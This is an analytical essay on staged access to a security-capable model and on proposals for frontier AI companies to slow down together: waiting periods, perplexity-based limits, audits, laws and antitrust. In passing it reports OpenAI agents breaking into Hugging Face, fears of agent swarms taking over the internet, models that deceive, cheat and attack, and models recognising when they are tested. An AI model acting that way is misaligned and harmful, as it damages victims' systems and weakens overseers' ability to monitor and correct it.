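The study's most encouraging result is that attackers exploited a smaller share of the new flaws. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing organisations' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese companies. Mosk calls the fall suggestive rather than established, because it is based on only 13 organisations and few attacks.

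But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's published flaws within three months of publication. The share exploited fell from 1.9% to 1% because the organisations published more flaws, up from about 340 a month before April to about 675 a month in April and May.

Fortunately, there is no sign that publishing hundreds of extra flaws gave attackers hundreds of new ways in. However, outsiders published more demonstration exploits as the number of flaws grew, which gives future attackers more to work with. Mosk's numbers are also too small to show a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

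A better test of the head start is whether attackers have fewer zero-days to use. The Glasswing organisations see attackers use only about four a month, and the number has not fallen. Mosk expects any fall to take time, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. So far, early access has removed many flaws that attackers were not using, and it may have stopped them from using some later.

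### Companies and countries left out

Restricting a model to selected partners leaves other organisations to defend themselves with weaker tools. The excluded Chinese companies make routers, cameras and phones that people use in many countries. Mosk found that the flaws attackers exploit in Chinese products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals combine into large networks of infected devices. A criminal can use a hijacked Chinese router to attack a hospital in Germany, so excluding the router's maker can also harm people outside China. But a Chinese company with access could pass the flaws the model finds to its government, which requires vendors to report flaws within two days.

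Friendly countries can also lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost them without warning. They argue that countries should negotiate guarantees of access, keep an open-weight model as a backup, and keep investing in basic security. They concede that basic failings still account for most successful break-ins, so losing a frontier model does not yet leave a country defenceless.

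Small companies benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows, but Project Glasswing's participants were unlikely to examine the booking system that a local clinic paid someone to write. If attackers get a comparable model first, they can search that system for flaws before the clinic can.

Safeguards can hinder defenders even when they have access to a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American frontier models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack. Axios reports that it used GLM-5.2 instead. That open-weight model was more useful to the victim than better models because its refusals were weak. Z.ai argues more broadly that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield". It offers maintainers free scans of their open-source code, but it also benefits from presenting a powerful hacking model as a public service.

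Independent researchers also lost some of their work. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history. The change was small for most individuals, about one fewer flaw every two years, and may partly continue an earlier decline. These researchers also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese companies' software. Companies without Mythos Preview may therefore have gained some help from researchers it had displaced.

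### Is a short head start still worth having?

Those who favour staged access can reply that it gave defenders a head start of sixteen days, whereas general sale on the same day would have given them none. The first partners also make software that billions of people use, so one fix at Google or Apple protects far more people than one at a small company. Anthropic can then widen access as its safeguards improve, which it began to do in June.

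This argument is strongest for flaws that only a very good model can find. Two similar models reading the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. If Microsoft runs Mythos Preview first and fixes what it finds, a criminal with a comparable model has to look for what Mythos Preview missed. Fixes can also ruin attacks that need several flaws at once. Suppose an exploit combines four flaws, and each has an independent 40% chance of having been fixed. The chance that all four still work is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. An attacker who needs only one flaw has a 60% chance that it still works and can look for another if it doesn't.

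Restricting a release helps defenders less when attackers rely on old flaws and weak passwords, as most still do. Finding more flaws can also make users who are slow to update temporarily less safe, because each published fix shows attackers where to look.

Companies with source code, money and automatic updates are likely to gain more from these models than attackers do. Google can search Chrome for flaws before release and update most copies within days. The owner of an old router may never install an update, and its maker may not have been allowed to use the best model to look for flaws. Carlini and colleagues predict that defenders will eventually benefit more, which is plausible for software that gets regular updates. For devices that rarely or never get updates, attackers will probably gain more, however long the head start.

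## Can the companies slow down together?

If all the leading companies slowed down together, defenders would have more time to fix flaws, and no company would lose customers for being careful. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for shared limits on AI development. They have not agreed on a limit, and none of the main current laws and agreements sets one.

### From an employees' letter to a waiting period

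In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this problem to the one in the release game. The letter is not binding, and thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for mechanisms to be ready for later use, not for a slower pace now.

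Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up work on its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
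2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. The only firm promises were about evaluators, and nobody committed to a particular speed.

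On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would cover only frontier companies, which would have to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it. Regulators could block any of these steps. They could also stop a company from passing certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei does not specify those levels.

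His most concrete idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to improve later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait.

How much this would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose staff using the current model would need 120 days to build the next one. The table shows how many days they would need if a new model sped up all their work but they could use it only after the wait.

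| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 100 | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| 3 times | 40 | 49 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 times | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

A 90-day wait delays the company by only 15 days if the new model speeds up the work a little, but by 81 days if it makes the work ten times faster. The rule would delay companies little today and most if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the situation Amodei fears. It would not stop progress from other sources, such as more chips.

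The exemption for safety work could be a weak point. If a model finds a bug in the training software, the fix may make the next model both safer and more capable. A company might also split one large improvement into several small ones, each too small to trigger the wait.

OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal a few hours later. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such limits need a measurement that all the companies accept, and OpenAI had suggested one eight days earlier.

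### Could perplexity serve as the limit?

In a post for OpenAI on 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

OpenAI's models have reached a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking models to work less well at that level, partly because models will be better at recognising when they are being tested. He thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements to pre-training as soon as 2027, and that safety research would not keep up.

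PYMNTS notes that OpenAI's chief scientist set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

The tokeniser causes the simplest technical problem. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, each with a total loss of 78. One company's tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens, so its model's average loss is 0.78 per token. The other company's cuts it into 130 tokens, so its model's average is 0.60. If the rule were that average loss must not fall below 0.70, the first company could carry on, but the second would already have broken it.

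Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says such limits would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff quickly replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. They are right that it is easy. If the passage has 300 characters, dividing by characters instead of tokens gives both models the same value, 0.26. Davidmanheim still thinks that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

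Differences in data are harder to correct. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which rivals cannot see and which may resemble code its models trained on. A public test would not work for long, because its text would end up in training data. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's model on it. But the companies would have to give it access to models right after pre-training, which they do not normally share.

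Pachocki acknowledges the problem with data, along with three others. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also doesn't measure gains made outside pre-training, including those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because part of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.60, improving from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and improving from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Near the lowest possible score, a small error in setting the limit could therefore allow a large jump in ability.

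The most serious of these problems for coding is that perplexity doesn't measure gains from later training. By Mowshowitz's reading, most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from that training, so OpenAI could still have made it even if companies had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity. Companies would also need to limit later training, which Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for.

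Companies could also game the measure. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks developers could easily make a model's perplexity worse while hardly harming the abilities they care about. A model might, for instance, learn to predict code well but comments badly. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game, although he agrees that it would be trivial to sabotage a model's perplexity on a known set of text.

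Stein-Perlman's other objection applies to any limit on finished models. A company waiting at the limit can keep discovering better training methods, and could jump ahead as soon as the limit is lifted. Anyone who stole those methods could jump ahead without waiting. He would rather cap computing power. But that cap allows more capable models whenever researchers learn to use chips more efficiently, while a perplexity limit does not. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers a perplexity limit for this reason, though he is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

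A limit measured on code would also restrict the ability the companies compete on. It would probably hold back attack skills too, but it makes agreement harder. The leading company would reach the limit first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. Hindustan Times reports that no figures from other companies are available, so outsiders cannot tell which company leads. OpenAI, at 0.76, would still have some room if the limit were 0.70.

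METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed the proposal and called perplexity a natural measure for limits, and Mowshowitz wants every frontier company to publish its figures. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to it. OpenAI still made a concession by publishing its figures, because they show competitors where it stands.

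### What the Accord and the laws require

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the Accord, as Gan describes it, each company should have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. It could still help a later agreement, because an auditor who already knows a company's systems could also check whether it has slowed down.

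The American government had already set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, through an executive order of 2 June (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Officials have sometimes gone further than voluntary review. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers, after officials found abilities similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. This delayed and limited access to the model, but it did not stop OpenAI from training the next one.

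The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers mainly apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so the Commission would find it much harder to act against a company that kept a model in-house and used it to build the next one.

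California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. He takes this as a sign that companies may file one document for the law and use another "for real".

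The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue talking. The channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but the agreement does not require either country to test or delay any model.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Speed of development | Testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
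| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | Yes, if a company takes part |
| White House Accord | No | No | Indirectly, through audits |
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Partly, by requiring disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No | Partly, by requiring disclosure |
| US–China incident channel | No | No | No |

### Would an agreement be legal?

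Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, customers would wait longer for them than they would if the companies competed. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American specialists fear a court might treat a joint slowdown as an unlawful agreement between competitors. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

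An agreement among AI companies to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes them careless.

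American courts treat some agreements more leniently, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance takes this approach to qualifying research ventures and joint work on standards. He thinks there is a case for treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But his model has no prices or customer demand, so it cannot show that customers would be better off. A law firm he cites says that even the regular meetings on standards under the Accord may raise competition concerns.

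It is reasonable to be suspicious of companies slowing down together, because doing so might also raise their profits. They could spend less on research, and each would have less reason to cut prices as OpenAI did in November.

*Coordinated pausing*, an older paper by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause some of its work. Other developers would be told and would pause related work too, and all of them would resume only once they met certain safety thresholds. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models, so the companies would have less need to discuss their plans with each other, though they would still have agreed to pause. Only a law removes the problem of agreement between rivals entirely, since each company would then slow down because the law requires it.

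### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to catch a company that secretly races ahead. They would work much like the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. In the first attempts, thezvi writes, Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, because both companies want to protect trade secrets. But an evaluator who cannot see trade secrets such as a company's training methods may be unable to tell whether a run is safety research or preparation for the next product.

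He also doubts that mandatory risk reports and audits would have much effect by themselves, because an unwilling company could follow the rules and still reveal little. He does not reject these measures, but he wants to know what would happen to a company that failed an audit. The Accord does not answer this, but under the approach in Amodei's second essay, regulators could block the training run or the release.

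### Companies and countries outside the agreement

American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That short lead limits how much time an agreement among American companies could gain.

Suppose the American companies lead by nine months and Chinese developers keep moving at the Americans' previous speed. If the Americans stop completely, the Chinese catch up in nine months. If the Americans continue at half speed, the Chinese catch up in 18 months, during which the Americans make progress that would have taken them nine months at full speed. The Americans gain nine months in both cases, and however they spread out the slowdown, the time they gain equals their original lead.

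Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability. An American lead of six to twelve months gives at most a year, so he needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead. He therefore wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions may make China less willing to cooperate, but they would give the Americans more time if China refused.

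The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn from American models and published research. If the leaders slowed down, the followers would have less to copy and might slow down too. But if someone stole the leaders' methods, the lead could disappear quickly.

Open-weight models raise the same problem within a country. An agreement has to include their developers before they publish the weights. Hindustan Times doubts whether these developers would accept a perplexity limit. If only companies with closed models obeyed the limit, open-weight developers would have time to catch up, and so would any attackers who use their models.

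### The case against slowing down

A slowdown delays the benefits of AI along with its dangers. Amodei, who argues for one, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who defend software against attacks would also wait longer for better tools.

The delay is worthwhile only if companies use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models, because these already deceive, cheat and attack. That is a good reason to expect useful research, but it doesn't show when a company could safely speed up again. Stein-Perlman, who favours pacing, thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it would be safe to resume.

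Other critics worry about who would control the limit. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they are supposed to restrain. He says big companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so most startups would avoid those costs, but a startup trying to join the frontier would not. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who says Amodei gives a regulator the power to stop AI without explaining what would keep the regulator honest.

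Political opposition may matter more than any of these arguments. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump among the main obstacles to a slowdown, alongside competition and profit. Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI, and his administration does not want to lose the American lead over China. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which might help Amodei's proposals. But Trump could veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

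### What has happened since November?

The clearest change is at Anthropic, which has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. The company wants to better protect the new model's parameters and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

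Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical seven-week lead, so Anthropic could lose customers by delaying. Investors did not seem worried. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and the shares may have been recovering after falling below their $83 issue price the week before.

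Anthropic is also testing a waiting period of its own, which it can end at any time. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research on making the next model more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once they have confirmed that it is safe to use inside the company. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the new model tripled the speed of the work in the earlier example, a 14-day wait would add 9 days to the project, compared with 40 for a 60-day wait.

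The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Axios reports that the company has pushed back its release schedule for frontier models.

The other companies show little sign of slowing down together. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models in November. On 30 November Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", but neither statement committed a company to a slower pace.

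Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the Accord's signers met officials in early December and agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have board committees review their compliance. Anthropic should have decided by then whether to start training its next model, and nothing in the Accord prevents its rivals from starting theirs first.
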